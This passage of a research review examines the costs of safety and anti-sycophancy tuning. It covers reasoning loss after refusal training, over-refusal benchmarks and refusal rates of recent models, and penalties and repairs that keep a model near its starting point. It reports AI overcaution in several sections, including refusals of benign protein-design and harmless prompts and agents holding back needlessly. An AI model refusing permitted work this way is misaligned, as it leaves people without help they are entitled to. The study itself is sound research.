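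It is less clear whether suppressing sycophancy makes models less tactful. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, the prompt against agreeableness lowered a score for how positively Llama judged users' mathematics, arguments and poems from 49.4 to 25.3. Losing undeserved praise is intended, but losing deserved praise is damage, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Removing the 1,000 weights left the score almost unchanged, at 49.9, so a developer can reduce deference on factual questions without reducing flattery.

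A tutor needs both tact and a willingness to disagree. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests models on statics, the study of forces in structures such as bridges. In one test, a student submits correct work but insists that it is wrong, and the model should reassure the student that it is right. GPT-6 Astra did so 96.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 90.5%. Some failures occur because the model can't solve the problem, so the benchmark also gives results for only the problems that the model had solved by itself. On these, the commercial models still rejected the student's correct work 12.4% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 25.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest, 1.6%.

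None of the studies here directly measures whether suppressing sycophancy makes a model worse at understanding its users. They measure whether models accept corrections, use evidence and keep their general abilities, but a model could do all of these and still get worse at inferring what a student believes or predicting how a patient will take bad news. Researchers could test this by giving a model students' wrong answers and asking which misconception produced each one, or by asking which of two replies a particular person would prefer. If training had changed only whether the model puts pleasing people ahead of telling the truth, it would do as well on these questions as before.

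## How safety tuning weakens reasoning and causes over-refusal

A lower mathematics score after safety tuning is unwanted damage, because nobody who trains a model to refuse requests for weapons wants it to become worse at mathematics. The clearest evidence of this damage comes from reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, most of them have the same structure as ordinary chat models. Their long reasoning comes from additional training, and later training can disturb it.

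### The Safety Tax experiments

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) followed a simplified version of the order in which DeepSeek built its R1 model, with reasoning training first and safety training second. They started from three open models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. Other developers had made these by training the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, on different reasoning data.

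They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses, going through the data five times. They compared two datasets:

- In DirectRefusal, the model's "thinking" is always the line "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal.
- In SafeChain, a long passage of reasoning, different for each request, comes before the refusal. Its creators generated this text with a larger DeepSeek model.

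Three tests measured reasoning. AIME24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The safety test used 1,000 harmful questions, and a classifier counted the harmful answers. These are the results for s1.1-32B, in percent.

| | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
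| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Safety tuning with DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average reasoning score by 30.9 points. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7.1 points. After DirectRefusal, the model scored 8 points lower than the chat model it came from, so about ten minutes of safety tuning on eight processors did more than undo the reasoning training.

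The other two models were tested only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 15.2 points and LIMO's by 14.6, compared with 23.2 for s1.1. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 1.0 point, or two questions, but its share of harmful answers only fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. With SafeChain, LIMO lost 8.1 points and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

The DirectRefusal losses are far too large to be due to chance. SafeChain's losses are less certain, since on s1.1 they amount to 3 problems on AIME24, 14 on GPQA and 21 on MATH500. They also conflict with the finding by SafeChain's creators that their data could improve reasoning on some tests. Two datasets and one training method are too little evidence for Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the trade-off seems unavoidable. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example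 responses, and acknowledge that reinforcement learning might give different results.

### Three possible causes

One explanation is that short refusals displace long reasoning. DirectRefusal trains the model to write one line of thought and stop, and the model may then do the same in mathematics, where stopping early badly hurts accuracy. This would explain why DirectRefusal does more damage than SafeChain in all three models.

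Another possible explanation is that the safety data differs from what the model would write itself. Training a model on text it would rarely produce requires larger changes to its weights, and these can affect unrelated tasks. This would explain why SafeChain barely affected the DeepSeek model, which is closely related to the model that wrote the data. Huang and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

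The third is that safety and reasoning depend on the same internal representations, so improving one necessarily disturbs the other. Ulurmak and Kurban review some evidence against a strong version of this. In several models, post-training seems to change refusals more readily than it changes the representations behind knowledge and reasoning. But they caution that the evidence covers selected models and doesn't show that reasoning is always unaffected.

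These explanations predict different results from rewriting the safety data. If the style mismatch causes the loss, putting the same refusals in the model's own words should prevent much of it. If shared representations cause the loss, it should remain, provided the model becomes equally safe.

### Rewriting safety data in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, ran this test. (The lead author of *Safety Tax* is also a co-author here.) Distribution-Grounded Refinement, or DGR, has three steps:

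1. Give the target model the reasoning from each safety example and ask it to express this in its own words. Do the same for the final response.
2. Discard any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or that comments on the instructions instead of following them, and keep the original text in those cases.
3. Fine-tune the model on the result in the usual way.

The team used s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, and three datasets of about 1,000 examples each: DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1's examples contain reasoning based on written safety policies. R1-ACT's examples follow fixed steps of understanding the request, judging its harm and responding. The reasoning score is the average score on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The safety score is the average percentage of safe responses on three sets of harmful prompts.

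| | Reasoning | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B before safety tuning | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 98.4 |

Rewriting prevented 77% of the loss from DirectRefusal, 58% of the loss from R1-ACT and 20% of the loss from STAR-1. In s1.1-32B, where the tests were slightly different, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average from 68.4% to 47.0%, while the rewritten version lowered it only to 60.1%.

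These models became about as safe with much less damage, so most of the loss from DirectRefusal and R1-ACT was not necessary for safety. This is strong evidence against shared representations as the main cause, though they could still explain some of the remaining loss, which is 9 to 16 points in the smaller model.

The other two explanations are harder to choose between. SafeChain showed that long reasoning in the safety data doesn't prevent damage. But DirectRefusal uses the same line of thought in every example, and a reasoning model asked to rephrase it a thousand times will produce varied and probably longer text. Rewriting may therefore have helped by changing the style, the length or the variety. An experiment could separate these by having the model write one-line refusals in its own style.

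When Xie and colleagues increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. When they kept the total at 600 and increased the rewritten share from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments appear to include the same condition, 600 original examples, yet accuracy was 16.4% in one and 29.0% in the other, so individual runs may vary a lot. The trends are too large for this variation to explain, but it could explain small differences between methods.

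In both experiments, models whose mathematics answers stayed closer to the original model's wording also reasoned better. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that a shift in the model's writing causes the loss of reasoning ability. The correlation is weaker evidence than the rewriting itself, because a model that has become bad at mathematics will write different answers whatever the cause.

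The low similarity also suggests that the tests may be counting some refusals as reasoning failures. Xie and colleagues attribute the low similarity to the models repeating stock lines from the safety data. Since they measured it on MATH500, this would mean that the models answered mathematics problems with phrases such as "I should not answer this question". Some MMLU-Pro scores also suggest that refusals are being counted as failures. Its questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, but the model trained on the original R1-ACT scored 4.3%. Since a model that had forgotten the subject could still guess, this one must often have given no usable answer, perhaps because it refused or ran out of space.

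If many of the wrong answers are refusals, the model may have kept much of its mathematical capability but learned to refuse questions it could answer. That would still be damage, but it should be easier to repair than lost capability. Counting the refusals among the wrong answers would be an easy way to find out, but Huang and colleagues don't report this count.

A model needs surprisingly little data to start refusing. After training on only 10 DirectRefusal examples, s1.1-7B gave safe responses to 89.3% of harmful prompts, up from 38.3%. Training on all 1,000 examples added another 10 points. Xie and colleagues think the training activates knowledge the model already has, since ten examples can hardly teach it what is dangerous. If the damage grows with the amount of data but most of the safety comes from the first few examples, a developer could avoid much of the alignment tax by training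 on fewer examples.

Another result suggests that the tax could disappear altogether. The team trained s1.1-7B on rewritten data using a memory-saving form of LoRA. Its reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly above the original, and 98.7% of its responses were safe. Oddly, the comparison run on the original data left the safety score unchanged at 38.3% and matched the untrained model's score on five of eight tests, as if the training had barely taken effect. The result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

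### Rewarding safe reasoning

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch in another way, because the model practises on responses that it has written itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used it to make reasoning models safer while protecting their other abilities. They first fine-tune the model on 100 safety examples. They then discard training prompts that the model already handles easily and favour those of moderate difficulty. During reinforcement learning, the model earns four rewards on harmful prompts:

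- for assessing in its reasoning whether the request is malicious
- for keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer
- for an answer that agrees with the reasoning
- for offering constructive advice along with the refusal

Sun and colleagues call these rewards verifiable, but the term usually has a stricter meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reserves it for rewards from "a simple deterministic function", such as one that checks whether a number is right. In Sun and colleagues' work, GPT-4o scores the safety rewards using written guidelines for each prompt. It agreed with human graders 90% to 94% of the time, which is good, but a model could still learn the grader's mistakes.

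To protect reasoning, the team mixes in mathematics, programming and general problems, and also modifies the safety updates. In each training step, the procedure computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g_s be the gradient for safety and g_r the gradient for reasoning. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩. If it is negative, a step that improves safety will make reasoning worse, and the method replaces g_s with

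g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ ÷ ‖g_r‖²) · g_r

Suppose a model has two weights, with reasoning gradient g_r = (1, 0) and safety gradient g_s = (−3, 4). Their inner product is −3, so the corrected safety gradient is (−3, 4) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). The correction removes the part that would have harmed reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged. Sun and colleagues prove that the only remaining harm to reasoning comes from the curvature of the loss function, and that it is small when the steps are small.

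The guarantee covers only the reasoning problems that go into g_r. At each step, the method considers a batch of reasoning problems and keeps those that conflict least with the safety gradient, so that the correction removes less of that gradient. This helps safety, but it leaves out the problems on which the safety update would harm performance most.

The results are still good. The team evaluated three DeepSeek models on five mathematics, programming and knowledge tests. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and tested its general knowledge on MMLU.

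| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Average of five tests | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | Average of five tests | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | Average of five tests | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| 671 billion | MMLU | 86.6 | 85.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on the other tests fell by only 0.7 points, a small loss by comparison. Some individual scores fell further. The same model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, dropped from 39.8% to 33.7%, or ten problems out of 166, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3.1 points on MMLU. The paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax is therefore slightly overstated.

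The gradient correction helped less than its prominence in the paper suggests. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model solved about 12 fewer of the 500 mathematics problems and two fewer programming problems. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning explains the small losses. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, lowered this model's score by 3.4 and 3.8 points, and ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered it by 4.0. The same STAR-1 data had lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' model by 17.1 points. The two teams used different models and tests, and Ulurmak and Kurban also stress that the measured alignment tax depends on how researchers train and evaluate a model.

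Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the loss in reasoning performance alone, so their figure does not include over-refusal. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless prompts across three tests. Afterward, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered the rate to 22.3%, still almost five times the original, though the resulting model had almost no safety tax by the paper's definition.

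### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a person who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, but a crude safety filter reacts to the word "kill".

Counting refusals of harmful prompts can't reveal this, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore compare two rates:

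discrimination = share of harmful prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

Statisticians call this Youden's J. It is zero for a model that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. The comparison is most informative when the harmful and harmless prompts share vocabulary and form, because the model then has to judge harm rather than rely on keywords.

XSTest, the first benchmark made to measure over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe ones. OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OR-Bench study tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

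XSTest is now too easy for commercial models but can still expose crude safety tuning. In Xie and colleagues' tests, s1.1-7B refused none of XSTest's safe prompts before safety tuning. It refused half of them after training on DirectRefusal, and almost as many after training on only 10 DirectRefusal examples. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which includes harmless requests that the model should answer, it refused only 19%. After training on 10 R1-ACT examples, all of them harmful, it refused 56%, because none of the examples taught it when not to refuse.

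### Refusal rates in 2026

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on several of these benchmarks in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of prompts the models refused. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench, FalseReject is a newer collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, and HarmBench contains harmful prompts.

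| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, refusals it wrote | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked requests | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |

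The last row adds requests that Anthropic's separate classifier stopped before or while the model was answering. Opus 5 looks like the most permissive model in the table until these requests are included, when it resembles GPT-5 mini. The other five models had few or no such blocks.

The pattern OR-Bench reported still holds here. Models that refuse more of HarmBench also refuse more of OR-Bench-Hard, except that GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3 Flash rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks.

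Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. A common method is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that". Across all his prompts, Jordan measured a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini with this method, but 20.9% when two language models classified the replies. The phrase search overcounts because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal and then answers anyway. It undercounts for Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, giving 7.0% instead of 11.5%.

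General benchmarks can also miss heavy over-refusal in one field. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set describe nearly the same task and differ mainly in the target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to a human receptor, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. The researchers call these requests benign, borderline and dual-use, respectively. They also wrote 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models.

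| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 87.7 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 81.7 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign requests as Opus 4.5, which already refused every dual-use and clearly harmful one. Opus 4.6 behaved almost exactly like 4.5. The change from 4.6 to 4.7 added 23 prompts to those the model usually refused, of which 21 were benign and two were borderline. On these prompts, the stricter behaviour increased over-refusal without measurably improving safety.

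Weidener and colleagues compute discrimination by treating the dual-use requests as the ones to refuse. On this measure, Grok 4.20 ranks first with 78.7 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only 13.2. But the dual-use requests have a legitimate research purpose, since a protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of an antidote, so people disagree about whether models should have the capability these requests test. Using the clearly harmful prompts instead raises Gemini's score to 92.2 and Grok's to 97.0, while Opus 4.7 stays at 23.4. These figures are rough because there are only 15 harmful prompts, but Gemini's ranking clearly depends on whether a researcher thinks models should answer the dual-use requests.

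Refusals are especially disruptive when a model works as an agent on a task with many steps. If each of five steps had an independent 10% chance of refusal, only 59% of tasks would finish. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) found that agents in workplace scenarios held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The benchmark has 51 scenarios built to provoke over-refusal and only 25 built to provoke wrongly proceeding, so the imbalance in everyday work may be smaller.

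### A loss of service, not of knowledge

A model that refuses a harmless question usually still knows the answer. The clearest cases are those in which a separate classifier stops the model from answering. Jordan found that across 7,664 prompts, Anthropic's classifier blocked 794 and Opus 5 itself refused 790. About half of the refusals therefore came from the classifier. They are not evidence of what Opus 5 knows, and Anthropic could remove them without changing the model's weights.

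Weidener and colleagues' results for Anthropic's models support the same conclusion. They classed 99.8% of these models' refusals as based on safety policy, although they had a separate category for claims of inability. They consider this uniformity consistent with a filter that applies a policy rather than a model that reasons about each case. When the model itself writes the refusal, repeating the question can sometimes produce an answer. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and gave them to it four more times. By his main counting rule, between 2% and 15% of these prompts, depending on the model, received both refusals and answers. In those cases, the model had the knowledge to answer even when it refused, though the exact shares depend heavily on how he treats borderline replies.

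A refusal fails a user who needs an answer just as much as a wrong answer does, but the user at least knows to look elsewhere. Huang and colleagues show both outcomes by asking s1.1-32B for the Spanish equivalent of the f-word. They count this as a harmful question, though a language student might have a legitimate reason to ask it. The original model reasons at length and finds the right word. After safety tuning with DirectRefusal, it refuses. After tuning with SafeChain, it considers several swear words and wrongly concludes that Spanish has no equivalent beginning with f.

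## Penalties that hold a model near its starting point

Fine-tuning a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at mathematics, partly because the training objective doesn't penalise losing that ability. A preservation regularizer, such as the retain loss in unlearning, penalises change. Developers also use a KL penalty, mix old text into the new training data, penalise changes to important weights, or average the old and new weights. These methods preserve different things because they compare the new model with the old one in different ways.

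### The KL penalty

For any prompt, a language model gives each possible response a probability. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new model's probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version, called the reference model:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum over responses y of new(y) × log(new(y) ÷ old(y))

It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the new model often gives responses that the old one rarely gave. Training with a KL penalty maximises

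average reward − β × KL(new ‖ old)

where β is the price of change.

Ouyang and colleagues used this penalty to train InstructGPT, with a reference model that had learned to imitate contractors' answers but hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. They added the penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, not to preserve its reading or French skills. When they later raised β to recover those skills, the reward fell significantly and scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference gave similar results. One likely reason is that they measured the divergence on customers' prompts, most of which are very different from reading tests, so the penalty protected reading only indirectly.

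### Old text, important weights and averages

Mixing in pretraining text protects such skills more directly. Ouyang and colleagues added a second term to the objective:

γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues added a term, weighted by γ, that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary pretraining text well. They found a value of γ that reversed the performance drops on DROP and SQuAD with little loss of reward, although the final InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on both. The term protects whatever the sampled text contains, so they warn that it may make undesirable behaviour more likely if that behaviour appears in the text, and they suggest filtering out toxic text first.

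A sample of old text can also underrepresent some of a model's abilities. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, suspect this happened in their experiments on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, because the sample was so small. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, which came to about 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion in the pretraining set. (The paper gives 0.03%, which seems to be a slip.)

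Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old text during the new training. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, designed it for networks that learn one task after another. It minimises

loss on the new task + sum over weights i of (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ,old is its value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ, the weight's Fisher information, measures how strongly the network's outputs on the old task depend on that weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs on weights that matter more. If λ is 1, moving a weight 0.1 away from its old value adds 0.5 to the penalty when Fᵢ is 100, but only 0.005 when Fᵢ is 1.

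EWC was tested on images of handwritten digits, with each new task made by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed pattern. Ordinary training on a new pattern quickly ruined performance on the old one. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the new pattern. With EWC, the network learned the new pattern and retained the old one. The weights EWC protects depend on the data used to compute F. If that data includes virology questions, EWC strongly penalizes changes to the weights that help answer them.

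The simplest method needs no data at all. After alignment training, the developer averages each weight with its old value:

averaged weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × aligned weight

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping training early, LoRA, an equal penalty on all weight changes, and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs. Each method reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Averaging was much more effective than a KL penalty. It also beat mixing in old text on common-sense questions and translation, but not on reading comprehension.

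Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the test scores, perhaps because these layers handle basic features of language that every task uses. Lin and colleagues therefore developed a version with a different α for each third of the network. On Zephyr-7B, it raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the share of the model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to a competitor's from 8.1% to 9.3%. These modest gains require almost nothing extra.

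They recommend α = 0.2, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment. Taken literally, the formula then produces a model that is four-fifths unaligned, so at least some loss of alignment seems likely.

### Penalties can't tell damage from success

None of these methods takes account of whether the developer wanted a change. A KL penalty is easy to work through because its objective has an exact solution, if the model can set its probabilities separately for every prompt:

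new(y) is proportional to old(y) × exp(reward(y) ÷ β)

Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmful biology requests and 2% of harmless biology questions, and answers the rest. The developer trains it with a reward model that scores a refusal one point higher than an answer when the request is harmful. But the reward model also reacts to words such as "virus", and scores a refusal half a point higher than an answer on the harmless questions.

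With β at 0.2, the reward multiplies the odds of refusing a harmful request by exp(1 ÷ 0.2), or about 148. The odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 16 to 1, so the model refuses 94% of these requests instead of 10%. The table shows the results for several values of β, in percent.

| Penalty weight β | Harmful requests answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.0 | 2.0 |
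| 0.1 | 0.0 | 75.2 |
| 0.2 | 5.7 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 54.9 | 5.3 |
| 1.0 | 76.8 | 3.3 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 almost eliminates the spillover, but the model goes back to answering most harmful requests. No single value of β gives good results on both spillover and harmful requests.

A KL penalty can be almost the same for a change the developer wants and one the developer would hate. If a model goes from refusing 10% of harmful requests to refusing all of them, the KL divergence from its starting point is log(1 ÷ 0.1), or 2.30 nats. If it goes from refusing 2% of harmless questions to refusing 75.2%, the divergence is 2.39 nats.

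The penalty also applies to removing sycophancy. If the reference model flatters users in 60% of its replies to a prompt, a model that never flatters them diverges from it by at least log(1 ÷ 0.4), or 0.92 nats, on that prompt. A developer who raises β to protect the model's mathematical ability also increases the penalty for ending the flattery.

Mixing in old text and averaging weights can also preserve the capability that training is meant to remove. Virology papers in the old text help preserve knowledge of virology, and averaging moves every weight back towards its old value, including the weights whose changes removed the target. Sun and colleagues' *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* describes KL penalties and old text as soft constraints, which shrink the overall update or penalise deviation but don't remove the part of the update that interferes with other skills. Projection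 methods try to remove that part.

### Penalising change only on protected prompts

The developer in the example could keep β at 1.0 but compute the penalty only on the harmless questions. The penalty then doesn't limit the change on harmful requests, so the best policy refuses all of them, while still refusing only 3.3% of the harmless questions. No setting in the table, where the penalty covers both kinds of prompt, does this well on both. At a β of 1.0, the model refuses harmless questions at the same low rate but answers most harmful requests. Lowering β to 0.1 stops it from answering almost any harmful requests, but it then refuses three-quarters of the harmless questions.

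The penalty works as intended only if the prompts are sorted correctly. It doesn't apply to a harmless question left out of the protected set, and since the faulty reward still favours refusing that question, the best policy refuses it every time. If a harmful request ends up in the protected set, the model answers it 76.8% of the time. The developer also has to decide where to put contested prompts. If the protected set includes vaccine researchers' questions, the penalty will preserve the model's answers to anyone who asks them.

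Real models also can't set their probabilities separately for each prompt, because all prompts use the same weights. Training on harmful requests will therefore shift the answers to similar harmless questions, and the penalty can only reduce that shift. This matters most when the developer is removing knowledge that both kinds of question need. A change in when the model refuses is easier to confine to harmful requests.

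The penalty also keeps training stable, so dropping it on harmful requests risks collapse. When Lin and colleagues set the KL coefficient below 0.05 in one reinforcement learning method, their models collapsed before reaching the highest possible reward, typically with sudden refusals and unfinished sentences. A developer could keep a small penalty on harmful requests. In the example, the model still answers almost none of them at β = 0.1. Alternatively, the developer could use a different reference model for those requests, one that already refuses them well.

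### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Even without a penalty, some training methods keep a model closer to its starting point than others. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated tests, including MMLU and HumanEval. The reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and rewarded only success. Because the results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs.

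The models trained by reinforcement learning improved on the new task while their scores on the old tests barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar gains only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop in the old scores.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small network that sorts digits into odd and even. Any even label is correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit, so the task has many perfect solutions, some much closer to the original network than others. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models.

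The size of the weight changes was a much poorer predictor of forgetting. Even when Shenfeld and colleagues weighted the changes by Fisher information, as EWC does, this measure explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the small network. This suggests that a developer who wants to predict forgetting should watch the model's outputs more than its weights, though it doesn't show that EWC fails to protect old skills.

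Reinforcement learning has this advantage because the model practises on its own responses. Each step makes the successful ones more likely, so the model moves gradually away from what it already does. Supervised fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would never have written. Shenfeld and colleagues checked this in two ways:

- They tested whether reinforcement learning does better because it also learns from wrong answers. A version that learned only from its own correct answers forgot about as little, while a method that learned from other models' right and wrong answers forgot about as much as supervised fine-tuning.
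- They trained the small network by supervised fine-tuning on the perfect solution closest to the original network. It forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

These results support the idea that part of the safety tax comes from safety data that differs from what the model would write itself. Xie and colleagues' rewriting of the data probably protected reasoning partly because it reduced this mismatch.

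*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is surprising because supervised fine-tuning in effect minimises a KL divergence that favours covering every kind of good response. Reinforcement learning minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which favours concentrating on a few, so it might be expected to lose old skills faster. In a simplified model, supervised fine-tuning can forget less if the starting distribution has a single peak, but reinforcement learning forgets less when there are several peaks, which is arguably closer to a real language model.

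A method that changes a model as little as possible is good at protecting capabilities but may be bad at removing them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the successful policy closest to the original. Suppose a model answers a harmful request 90% of the time and refuses in three different ways 6%, 3% and 1% of the time. If the reward accepts any refusal, the closest successful policy gives those refusals 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The model stops giving the answer but need not lose the knowledge behind it. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to suppress a capability rather than remove it, unless the reward also depends on attempts to bring the capability back.

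### Repairing the damage afterwards

A developer who trained without any of these penalties can still try to undo the damage. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a repair called DG-Hard, which needs only the original weights and the fine-tuned ones. They assume that fine-tuning makes two kinds of change at once. One is a small number of strong, organised changes that teach the new task. The other is a large amount of weak noise, which builds up because training uses small random batches of data and has no incentive to clean up after itself. The repair tries to keep the organised changes and delete the noise:

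1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned weights, one grid of numbers (a matrix) at a time.
2. Split the difference into simple patterns that add up to the whole. A standard procedure, the singular value decomposition, does this and gives each pattern a strength.
3. Delete every pattern weaker than a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength, a value that statisticians derived for separating a signal from random noise.
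4. Add the remaining patterns to the original weights.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven tasks each and gave all 14 resulting models nine other tests. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. The worst case was the Qwen model trained on medical questions, whose score on the mathematics test GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair raised that score to about 82%, but it brings back information from the original weights, so the recovery doesn't show that the fine-tuned model could still do mathematics.

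The table compares three repairs, with figures in percent. Weight averaging is the same kind that Lin and colleagues studied, and FAPM reverses changes to individual weights.

| | Lost points recovered | Gains on other tests kept | Accuracy on the new task kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9 | 73.1 | 97.3 |
| Weight averaging | 76.3 | 55.8 | 97.5 |
| FAPM | 86.9 | −6.2 | 77.8 |

DG-Hard and averaging repaired about the same amount of damage, given margins of error of four to five points, but DG-Hard kept more of the incidental gains. Abro and Tahir also scored how well each fine-tuned model balanced old and new skills, and the better method depended on the model family. DG-Hard won six of the seven Qwen comparisons and tied the other, while averaging won four of the seven Llama comparisons and tied two.

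### Would a repair restore what a developer removed?

Abro and Tahir also report that the repair restores safety lost in fine-tuning, although it uses no safety data. They measured how often the original, fine-tuned and repaired versions of a model refused harmful prompts from HarmBench and safe prompts from XSTest. The table gives the refusal percentages for the three versions in that order.

| Model and new task | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
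|---|---|---|
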